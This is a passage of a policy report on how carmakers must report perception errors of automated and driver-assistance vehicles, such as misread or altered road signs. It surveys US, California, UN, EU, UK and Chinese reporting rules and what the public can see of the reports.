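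That would still put an injured person at a disadvantage. One car's recording may show that it missed a stop sign, but the evidence that hundreds of others had missed the same sign may exist only in the pooled data. Lawmakers could provide that a manufacturer loses the protection if it fails to act on a warning within a set time. Manufacturers would still have an incentive to look for weaknesses, and they would also have one to repair them.

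Published totals create another problem, because a manufacturer that looks harder for errors will seem to make more of them. Suppose two vehicle models each misread 100 signs. One detects 80% of its errors and sends 80 reports, while the other detects 20% and sends 20. A newspaper that ranked them by reports would conclude that the first model makes four times as many errors as the second.

An independent laboratory could drive both models past the same set of altered signs and measure the share of errors each detector catches. Dividing each model's reports by its detection rate gives 80 / 0.8 = 100 errors for one and 20 / 0.2 = 100 for the other, so the estimated totals are equal. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the test matches real driving, since a detector may catch errors more easily on the laboratory's signs than on a faded sign in the rain.

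PARTS avoids unfair rankings by keeping each manufacturer's comparison private. This protects manufacturers whose sensitive detectors produce more reports, but also those whose cars really are worse. Publishing detection rates and pass counts next to the number of reports would be fairer to buyers.

### What to publish before a repair

Naming the vehicle model that has a weakness lets buyers avoid it and researchers check the claim. But a detailed description of the weakness may also help someone exploit it. Security researchers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the manufacturer privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish.

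A common deadline is 90 days. Four of the five Waymo repairs with a known start and finish would have met it, though incidents continued after two of them. A deadline stops a manufacturer from delaying forever, but the cars may still be unsafe when the details come out.

Wang and colleagues published their methods and results but did not name the car that missed the STOP sign. Owners of the five models on their list know only that theirs has a one-in-five chance of being the vulnerable one, which is too vague to act on. Other researchers can't easily repeat the test on the same model. But if Wang and colleagues had named the car, attackers would have known which model to target.

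McAfee took the opposite approach with its taped speed limit sign and named the cars and the camera, so drivers could stop letting cruise control follow detected speed limits. The case for naming the vehicle model is much stronger when no repair is coming, as with those older cameras, because secrecy may slow attackers but also keeps owners from protecting themselves.

Publicity can also bring a weakness to the regulator's attention, even if the manufacturer ignores the researcher who found it. According to Simshauser, NHTSA reviews vehicle cybersecurity incidents disclosed by researchers, presented at hacker conferences, or reported in the media.

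Researchers have fewer ways to get fleet data than to get a car to test. In aviation, they can search a public database of ASRS reports with the names removed. People have searched it more than 420,000 times since 2006. A similar database for cars could describe repaired weaknesses by type of sign, camera and software version. It would not need clips or exact addresses, but it should include pass counts so that researchers can calculate rates.

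Warnings about a place need less caution than warnings about a vehicle model. If several models misread the same sign, the independent body could send the sign's location to every manufacturer and to the city the same day. The city can clean or replace the sign long before anyone repairs the software.

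## What United States law requires companies to report

Carmakers can choose whether to join a data partnership such as PARTS, but US law requires them to file some other reports. None of the required federal reports is specifically for perception anomalies. A company usually has to report when there is a crash, when someone makes a claim against it, or when it finds a safety defect.

### Early warning reporting

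Early warning reporting, under Part 579 of the federal transportation regulations, is the older of the two main federal schemes. Congress ordered it in 2000, after a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tires. Manufacturers send NHTSA regular reports on deaths, injuries and other possible signs of a defect.

NHTSA concluded that these reports were inadequate for finding defects in automated driving. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives several reasons:

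- Manufacturers report only once a quarter, which is too late for a prompt investigation of a crash.
- They report a death only if someone outside the company has claimed or alleged a defect.
- The reports do not identify vehicles with automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance.
- Small manufacturers need not report injuries, and companies that only operate automated vehicles need not report at all.

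The need for an outside claim is a particular problem for perception errors. If a Level 2 car misses a stop sign and crashes, the driver is still responsible for watching the road, so victims may blame the driver and never mention the software.

### What triggers a report under the Standing General Order

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order to fill these gaps. It served the first version on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, and an amendment that August made no substantive changes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021). A second amendment followed in April 2023. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since June 16, 2025. It binds only the 106 companies it now names, including carmakers, taxi operators and suppliers such as Mobileye and Nvidia.

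Companies must report a crash on a public road only if the automation was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. The reporting deadline depends on the damage and the type of system.

| Event | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
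| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Misread sign without a crash | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company learns of the crash, even if it has not verified the facts.

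The 30-second rule covers some crashes in which the software's error happened well before the impact. A car at 65 mph travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. If its software misreads a speed limit and the driver takes control ten seconds before the crash, the crash still falls under the rule.

The definition of a crash is also broad. A vehicle counts as involved if its steering or braking contributes to a collision between others. For example, if a driverless taxi brakes for a fake stop sign and the two cars behind it collide, the taxi's operator may have to report the crash even though nothing touched the taxi.

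The third amendment relaxed several requirements. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains that its follow-up often began several days later anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash.

The amendment also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes solely because a vehicle was towed away. If a Level 2 car misses a lane closure, hits a barrier and is towed away, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash unless it meets one of the more serious criteria. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized this change.

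Several companies, such as a carmaker and its software supplier, might once have reported the same crash, but now only one of them must, unless they have different information. NHTSA found that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. But the change may make a weakness shared by several brands harder to find, because the supplier may no longer appear as a reporting company.

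A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report filed 30 days late could therefore cost up to about $836,000. The order will expire on April 24, 2028, three years after it was issued, unless NHTSA replaces or extends it.

### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal information or details that companies claim are confidential business information. Companies can make that claim for three items: the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its design conditions (the roads, weather and speeds it is built for), and the narrative of the crash.

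| Item | What NHTSA receives | What the public file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Automation version | Its name | Nothing, if the company claims confidentiality |
| Within design conditions? | The company's answer | Nothing, if the company claims confidentiality |
| Narrative | The full text | The text without the parts claimed as confidential |
| Date | Day, month and year | Month and year |
| Vehicle identification number | The full number | All but the last six digits |
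| Fleet size and mileage | Not required | Not available |

To find a shared weakness, an outsider most needs the software version and the crash narrative. The version could show whether several crashes involved the same software, and the narrative could show whether the vehicles made the same mistake. With both removed, ten crashes caused by one faulty release look much like ten unrelated crashes of the same vehicle model.

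Even an unredacted version entry may not identify the exact software in a car. The order requires "the name, such as a trade name or other designator", and a company might meet that requirement with a product name that covers dozens of software versions. When NHTSA investigated Tesla's crashes in poor visibility, it separately asked the company for each car's software version.

A company claims confidentiality for an item by ticking the box beside it. In the narrative, it must also bracket the words it wants to keep confidential. It then sends NHTSA a letter justifying the claim, a certificate, and versions of the report with and without the confidential information. NHTSA wants these claims to be narrow, but if a claim is properly filed, it withholds the information until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

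*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in two recent fatal crashes, Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two cars made the same perception error or stopped for unrelated reasons.

*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) says that Tesla also redacted details about a car that crossed a highway median and killed a man, although Tesla confirmed in its report that driver assistance was engaged. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem with federal records of three other deaths. "Engaged" means only that the system was on within the 30-second window, not that it caused the crash.

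Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) replies that federal law bars the agency from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments. The agency says it will keep reviewing which redacted details it can publish.

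NHTSA withholds part of each vehicle's identification number but adds a code that shows when two reports concern the same vehicle. A similar code for each software version would let outsiders find clusters of crashes involving the same version without revealing the version's name or describing the software, provided that companies had to report the exact version.

### A misread sign without a crash

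In the earlier example, model A's cars sent their manufacturer 40 anomaly reports about one sign in a month. If none of the misreadings led to a crash, the Standing General Order would not require the manufacturer to report them.

Suppose one misreading in 1,000 leads to a reportable crash. The sign would then cause such a crash about once every 25 months, after roughly 1,000 misreadings. NHTSA would receive one report, and the manufacturer would already have had most of the evidence for two years.

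The manufacturer must notify NHTSA if it decides the weakness is a safety defect. Until then, the agency depends largely on other sources. The order does not require companies to report "non-crash incidents", although it states that NHTSA will consider information about them and may open an investigation because of them.

Such information can arrive by petition. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence included three links to videos on social media. On October 9, the agency opened a review of an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Its summary lists no crashes and no reports from the manufacturer.

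The taxis may have misread the signs, used an outdated map, or read the limit correctly and driven too fast anyway. The videos mainly show how fast the cars were going, but anomaly reports could help distinguish between these explanations. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition and investigate.

### Crashes that manufacturers do not hear about

A company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Driverless taxis usually record and transmit detailed data, so their operators soon learn of a crash. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some cannot send the manufacturer data showing that they crashed or that driver assistance was on. According to NHTSA, a company must update a report when it receives new information but does not have to seek more.

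Ford's driver assistance system, BlueCruise, is the best-documented example. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash through social media, and of a fatal crash in Philadelphia a month after it happened, when federal investigators contacted the company. At the time, Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to close this gap by making companies identify and report crashes whenever they are technically able to receive data from their cars. NHTSA kept the existing rule and pointed out that a company must act on information from any source, not only from its vehicles. But the rule does not require a company to collect that information.

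Consumer Reports has also said that many companies "drastically underreported" crashes. The Ford cases support the claim that serious crashes can go unnoticed, but they do not show how many are missing. NHTSA checks company reports against police reports, news stories and owner complaints. These checks will miss a crash if nobody involved knew or mentioned that driver assistance was on.

### The 2026 renewal

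Federal agencies need approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect information from companies. NHTSA obtained a three-year approval for the order in March 2023 and asked for another in 2026. It estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, equivalent to about ten full-time employees, down from 31,319 hours under the previous version.

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, including 3,704 initial reports on Level 2 cars and 5,425 on automated driving systems. It estimates that each will take two hours of work, with one hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager.

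Consumer Reports supported the renewal. In its January 2026 survey of 2,228 US adults, 89% said companies should have to report collisions and other incidents in which self-driving vehicles endanger safety. That wording would include some incidents without a crash.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers, opposed continuing the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA had based its estimate of the workload on the wrong count, because manufacturers must review many crashes to find the few they have to report. The Alliance's figures show an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under early warning reporting between 2018 and 2022. It did not say how long each takes to check, but at half an hour each, the work would add 9,000 hours a year to NHTSA's estimate. Not all of those claims involve cars with driver assistance.

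It also asked NHTSA to:

- end all reporting for Level 2 cars
- shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds
- stop requiring reports of crashes with less than $1,000 in damage
- count the five-day deadline in business days

The shorter window would exclude a crash in which the driver took control ten seconds before impact. NHTSA defended the 30-second window as allowing for the handover of control to the driver and for drivers' confusion about whether the system is on. It kept Level 2 reporting because those reports had contributed to many investigations.

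By model year 2025, roughly half of new US vehicles offered Level 2 steering assistance. The Alliance's strongest argument is that a duty covering so much of the market should come from a regulation that the public can comment on before it takes effect, not from an order that NHTSA imposes by itself.

In May 2026, NHTSA answered 14 comments on the order and kept it unchanged. It declined to ask for mileage, saying that the order provides early warning and is not meant for comparing companies. NHTSA can ask for mileage if it investigates, but without that data it may be hard to tell which crashes justify an investigation.

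The agency also refused to add near misses and collisions that the automation avoided, because they would increase the reporting burden. The same objection would apply to anomaly reports. The invented fleet from earlier sends about 100 false alarms a day from signs alone. If employees spent two hours on each, they would need 73,000 hours a year, almost four times NHTSA's estimate for the entire industry. Anomaly reporting would therefore have to be automatic, with totals for each sign and software version instead of a form for every event.

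### California's reports on disengagements and system failures

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the automation switches off because of a failure or the test driver has to take over for safety. Companies described the cause of each disengagement and reported the miles each vehicle had driven in automated mode.

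These reports were closer to anomaly reports than anything NHTSA collects. They did not require a crash, they included a measure of exposure, and Waymo listed "perception discrepancy" among the causes it reported. But they covered only testing, not driverless taxis already in commercial service. Companies also used their own judgment about when a takeover was necessary for safety, which made their figures hard to compare.

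A revision the department first proposed in April 2025 shifts the focus from disengagements to system failures, meaning malfunctions that keep the automation from driving reliably. It also covers hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Hard braking data could reveal a fake stop sign, but missing a hidden stop sign might not count as a system failure if the software was working as designed.

Under state law, regulators can also learn of an error that causes no crash. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. A driverless taxi that runs an altered stop sign could be reported this way if an officer sees it. Because an officer must be present, the notices would cover only a small share of misreadings.

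California's rules may not last. NHTSA says it wants federal requirements to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules, and the Alliance wants a ban on separate state reporting. A single national system would make vehicles easier to compare, but if it copied the Standing General Order, regulators would lose the information California collects on events that don't involve a crash.

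### Planned federal rules and bills

NHTSA plans to turn the Standing General Order into a permanent regulation, which would answer the Alliance's objection about procedure. The law firm Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported, when the order was still set to expire in April 2026, that a proposal was due in November. The proposal was therefore due by November 2025 at the latest, but NHTSA was still only planning it in May 2026. Commenters could use the comment period to ask for exact software versions, pass counts or anomaly totals.

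A separate rulemaking concerns how automated vehicles should behave. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would define "behavioral competencies", or driving skills, with tests to measure them. He hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's federal agenda scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026.

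Morrison wants objective tests, so manufacturers can know for certain whether their vehicles pass. Such tests could catch software that misses ordinary stop signs or lane closures. They are less suited to adversarial inputs, because a vehicle can pass every fixed test and still misread a sticker that someone designs afterward. The agenda also mentions metrics for tracking safety outcomes, which could include the rate of perception anomalies, though NHTSA has not proposed this.

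Members of Congress have also introduced bills. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require companies to prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an automated driving system is safe enough. A safety case could explain how a company looks for shared weaknesses, but it would not by itself give the regulator ongoing reports. The AV Safety Data Act would expand crash reporting to include data on mileage and unplanned stops. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

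## What United Nations, European and other rules require

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a government authority must check and approve each type of vehicle before a carmaker may sell it, a process called type approval. The authority can impose duties that continue after the sale and can withdraw the approval if the carmaker neglects them.

Regulators that use type approval can ask for more than crash reports. New UN rules on automated driving systems cover some failures that cause no collision, and an older UN rule on cybersecurity requires manufacturers to look for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Whether these rules cover a doctored road sign depends on how they define a few terms.

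### The two UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two closely related rules on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 works through type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, monitor and report on how their vehicles perform, and install a data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

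Neither rule covers Level 2 driver assistance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers those systems and has its own section on monitoring.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), member countries have six months from July 30, 2026, to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that entry into force would take about a month. The regulation will not bind countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it.

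GTR 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start a national process to adopt some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. The law firm Sidley expects in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may still influence American regulators. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on data monitoring and reporting. The public can comment until July 31, 2027.

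### Which occurrences manufacturers must report

In-service monitoring and reporting matter more in these rules than in older vehicle regulations. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on them, and on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This approach suits adversarial inputs, which the writers of fixed tests cannot anticipate.

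Consumer Reports (2026) describes three kinds of report in the draft GTR. The manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of a critical occurrence, sends short-term reports on critical and significant occurrences, and reports periodically on broader trends.

Severe collisions are the clearest critical occurrences. The draft's thresholds included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and that a light bump can disable a sensor and leave a car undrivable. It wanted thresholds like those in the US Standing General Order. These would narrow the injury criterion to injuries that involve a trip to a hospital, but would change the towing criterion less, because the US order also counts towing for automated driving systems.

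A misread sign is more likely to fall under another category, failure to meet the driving requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarizes a proposal to remove collisions from the guidance on this category because manufacturers already have to report them as critical occurrences. The category must therefore also cover events other than collisions.

Two driving requirements in the draft GTR are relevant to signs. The system must detect and respond to objects and events that matter for its driving, and it must comply with traffic rules. If a sticker prevents the software from recognizing a STOP sign, the duty to report probably depends on what the car does next.

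| What happens | Is it reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives through an empty junction without stopping | Probably | It failed to respond to the sign and broke a traffic rule |
| The camera misses the sign, but the stored map makes the car stop | Probably not as a single event | The car drove correctly |
| The car brakes hard for a fake STOP sign, and nothing hits it | Unclear | It reacted to an object, but to the wrong one |
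| The car drives through, and no detector or person notices | Probably, but no report will follow | The manufacturer does not know about it |

These answers are interpretations of the requirements, and no authority has yet applied them to a real case. The second row matters most for early detection. If map data corrected the same misread sign in a hundred cars, the manufacturer would have strong evidence of a shared weakness, but the regulator might learn of it only through a periodic report, if at all.

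Draft guidance may settle some of these questions. It covers reportable occurrences, with explanations and examples, but adds no new obligations. The World Forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Who could compare the reports

Under type approval, a manufacturer deals mainly with the authority that approved its vehicle. Two manufacturers can get approval in different countries. Reports about the same doctored sign may then go to different authorities, neither of which could compare the two vehicle models.

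The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who register vehicles and license drivers, asked for an international database of safety-relevant incidents and software updates, in which regulators and researchers could look for patterns across borders (AAMVA, 2026). The UN working party on automated vehicles has a narrower plan for 2027, to develop provisions for exchanging information about driving scenarios. If a scenario included the image of the sign and the software version, another manufacturer could replay it on its own system.

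A second phase of UN work will run until January 2029 and may change the reporting rules, as the documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show. Three of the topics affect shared weaknesses:

- The UK has raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. One authority could then follow a supplier's system across several brands. The UK also warned that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility could become unclear.
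- Japan wants the group to consider end-to-end systems, whose errors are hard to reproduce or trace to a root cause.
- The European Commission presented research on measures that warn of danger before a crash.

The Commission's research used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well two measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. Regulators could use such measures to count near misses, which happen far more often than crashes. But a car that runs a STOP sign at an empty junction has no vehicle ahead, so neither measure would show anything unusual.

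### What the data recorder keeps

The UN rules require a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. In April 2026, the experts responsible for the recorder agreed to correct the draft GTR to require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). At 30 mph, a car travels about 94 meters in 7 seconds, so the images would usually show the approach to a sign.

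This works only if the trigger comes soon after the misreading. If a car misreads a speed limit and crashes 20 seconds later, the saved images start 13 seconds after the error. If forty cars misread a sign without setting off a trigger, their recorders may keep no picture of it. The recorder can help explain a crash, but it is a poor substitute for a clip saved by the anomaly detector.

Investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface that follows a public standard, wherever the manufacturer stores it. The car's display must also show when someone switched the system on or off, with limits on access to the exact times for data protection reasons (GlobalAutoRegs). Manufacturers must supply the information needed to interpret the data, which is essential for perception errors because outsiders cannot otherwise tell which object class a code represents.

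The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft gave "authorized entities" access without defining who they are or what legal process they must follow. This gap affects safety research as well as privacy, because an independent body comparing several brands would need to know whether it counts as an authorized entity.

### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The EU adopted rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve these vehicles for three uses: transport within a predefined area, trips along a predefined route between fixed points, and automated parking in predefined facilities. The first use could include a driverless taxi service in one city, but not a private car that drives itself wherever the owner likes.

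The regulation's definition of operational safety includes hazards that arise without any fault in the system, such as false or missed detection. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave a missed road sign out of its safety case just because the camera and computer worked as designed.

The 2022 text has three reporting stages:

1. The manufacturer notifies the authorities without delay of a critical occurrence, meaning a collision with an injury, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold.
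2. It reports certain other safety problems that it needs to remedy within one month.
3. It reports every year on how safely the system has performed.

The first two kinds of report go to approval authorities, market surveillance authorities (which check products already on sale) and the Commission. The regulation also covers non-critical occurrences, which include defects and other circumstances that may have affected safety without causing an accident. A STOP sign that a whole fleet misses would fit this description, and the manufacturer might have to report it within a month if the software needed a repair. A single odd reading that caused no unsafe driving probably would not qualify.

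On March 3, 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended the regulation. One change requires the manufacturer to use its arrangements with organizations that help develop, build or operate the automated driving system, including suppliers where relevant, to ensure that its safety management system meets the requirements. This could make it easier for a carmaker to get information about a weakness from its perception supplier, but it does not entitle the carmaker to see what other brands have reported about the same software.

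A broader EU law on vehicle approval, Regulation 2018/858, also requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities immediately if a vehicle presents a serious risk. This duty covers Level 2 cars and applies even if there has been no crash. Like the duty to report a safety defect in the United States, it starts only once someone recognizes how serious the problem is.

### Level 3 cars under UN Regulation No. 157

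UN Regulation No. 157, which is older and narrower than Regulation 185, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that both Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for driverless vehicles require proof that a system poses no unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users.

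After sale, manufacturers must monitor incidents that the system causes and look for gaps in its safety. They must report critical incidents to the approval authority. The regulation's examples of these include possible safety gaps as well as collisions, so a pattern of missed lane closures could count even if no one had crashed. However, manufacturers have considerable freedom to decide when a gap is critical.

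The required recorder logs events such as a request for the driver to take over, an emergency maneuver or a detected collision, with the time and the software version. It does not have to keep images. An investigator could learn from the log that ten cars running the same software version made an emergency maneuver at the same hour of the day, but not what their cameras captured.

BMW says it monitors its Level 3 system in customers' cars to find deviations from expected behavior, and it wants precautionary measures ready, because developers may overlook a hazardous scenario or the mix of scenarios may change. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that all parameters were within expected norms. It doesn't give the parameters, the number of cars or the distance driven, so outsiders can't judge how rare an undetected weakness would have to be to stay within those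 norms.

### Whether a doctored sign is a cyberattack

UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, applies to far more vehicles than the rules on automated driving, because it also covers ordinary cars. In the EU it has been compulsory for newly registered passenger and goods vehicles since July 7, 2024. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) summarizes the main duties. A manufacturer must monitor for and respond to threats and vulnerabilities affecting its vehicle types, including after the cars are on the road, and manage its dependence on suppliers. It must report at least once a year.

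The report goes to the approval authority or its technical service. It covers the results of the monitoring, including new cyberattacks, and confirms that the manufacturer's protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's cybersecurity management certificate, which the manufacturer needs for type approval.

The regulation does not explicitly include or exclude doctored signs, but its definitions of a threat and a vulnerability are broad. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organization or a person, and a vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. Neither definition requires the attacker to connect to the car or break into its software, so a sticker that makes a car accelerate toward 85 mph in a 35 mph zone seems to satisfy both.

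The definition of cybersecurity is narrower, covering the protection of vehicles from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign does not threaten any component, because the camera records the sign correctly and the computer runs the software as designed. The misreading would then be a performance limitation, covered by ISO 21448 and the rules on automated driving.

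An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including false messages, such as fake satellite positioning signals, and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. Fake positioning signals closely resemble doctored road signs, because both feed the car false information from outside without altering its software. The list does not mention altered road signs or printed patterns, but manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk.

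A sign altered to fool perception software probably counts as a cyber threat, and the weakness it exploits probably counts as a vulnerability. But no approval authority appears to have published a decision confirming this, and a manufacturer that disagreed could leave such signs out of its yearly report. The World Forum could remove the doubt by adding altered signs to the annex.

This rule requires manufacturers to monitor for vulnerabilities as well as attacks, so an anomaly can be relevant even if nobody caused it deliberately. A duty limited to attacks would seldom apply, because it is rarely clear from an anomaly report whether anyone intended the failure. If engineers find that a concert advertisement makes a car miss a STOP sign, they have found a vulnerability, because an attacker could copy the printed pattern.

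Research can also start this process, because ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, allows manufacturers to use researchers as a source of information on new threats. The road tests in which a sticker kept one production car from detecting a STOP sign should therefore have prompted the car's manufacturer to evaluate the weakness, even if no attacker had ever used it.

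With yearly reporting, the authority might not learn of a weakness confirmed in February until the manufacturer files its report the following January, eleven months later. The manufacturer must still respond to the weakness within a reasonable time, so the delay mainly affects other companies whose vehicles might share it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines. A company must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, followed by a notification within 72 hours and a final report. These go to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the act exempts vehicles that fall under EU vehicle safety law. It could cover a separate product, such as a driver's phone app, but the car itself remains subject to the duty under Regulation 155.

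### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than a driver, responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. As a condition of authorization, the government can require the company to collect and share information. A company that withholds safety-relevant information or supplies false information can commit an offense. The offense is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

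The act also covers traffic infractions that would be offenses if a human driver committed them. A driverless taxi that runs an altered STOP sign could therefore be investigated even if it doesn't hit anything. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do.

The triggers and deadlines for reports depend on detailed regulations and on the conditions in each authorization. The government's target for full implementation is the second half of 2027, so there is still time to include perception anomalies and the number of passes. The Transport Secretary must publish a yearly report on how authorized vehicles perform in general. This report could reveal a common problem with road signs, but the act does not require it to list individual misreadings.

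### China's rules

China's 2021 rules for road trials of automated vehicles require a company to notify provincial and city authorities within 24 hours if a crash kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. The company must also report on the trial at regular intervals. Those regular reports could include a misread sign that did not lead to a crash, but the 24-hour requirement does not apply to it.

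China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types from July 1, 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions. China may therefore have similar categories of reportable occurrences, which would help a manufacturer compare reports from both markets. A separate Chinese standard already requires recorders for automated driving.

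### The limits of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days and sooner in the worst cases. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights, so a misread road sign that caused no harm would not qualify.

The reporting duty doesn't apply to perception software that serves as a safety component of an approved vehicle, because the act exempts such systems from most of its provisions and leaves them to EU vehicle law. An in-car AI system unrelated to driving safety, such as one that infers a passenger's emotions, could still fall under the act's ordinary rules.

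The act may still influence how manufacturers build perception software. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements include protection against inputs designed to make a model err, so resistance to adversarial signs could become a condition of vehicle approval. The Commission does not have to take into account the act's duty to report serious incidents.

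In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to a UN group that vehicle manufacturers run an AI management system alongside those for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover training data, changes to a model and monitoring in use. An auditor could then ask how a company found and corrected a shared weakness, but the proposal would not by itself provide the authority with regular reports.

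### What the public can see

Manufacturers share most of these reports only with authorities. AAMVA wants public totals for each manufacturer, including near misses, traffic violations and how often software is updated. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that detailed reports would expose trade secrets and that lawyers in the United States could use them against manufacturers. Totals for each software version, with the number of signs the vehicles passed, would meet much of AAMVA's demand without revealing how a system works.

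The UN and EU vehicle rules in the table below can require reports of some dangerous misreadings that cause no crash, but none of them requires a report of every perception anomaly. The British rules could do so once the government settles the details.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | Certain crashes with automation on | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Monthly file with some details withheld |
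| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Critical and significant occurrences, including some driving failures without a crash | Prompt notice, then short-term and periodic reports | Approval authority | No reports yet |
| GTR 26 | Similar occurrences, where a country adopts the text | Same three stages | National authority | Depends on national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (2022 text) | Critical occurrences, other problems that need a remedy, and yearly performance | Without delay, 1 month and 1 year | Approval authorities, and for urgent reports also market surveillance authorities and the Commission | No general duty to publish |
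| EU Regulation 2018/858 | A vehicle that presents a serious risk | Immediately | Approval and market surveillance authorities | Usually public if there is a recall |
| UN Regulation 157 | Critical incidents, including possible safety gaps | When they occur | Approval authority | No general duty to publish |
| UN Regulation 155 | Results of monitoring for cyberattacks, threats and vulnerabilities | At least once a year | Approval authority or technical service | No general duty to publish |
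| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on regulations and authorization conditions | Depends on the same rules | UK government | Yearly report on general performance |
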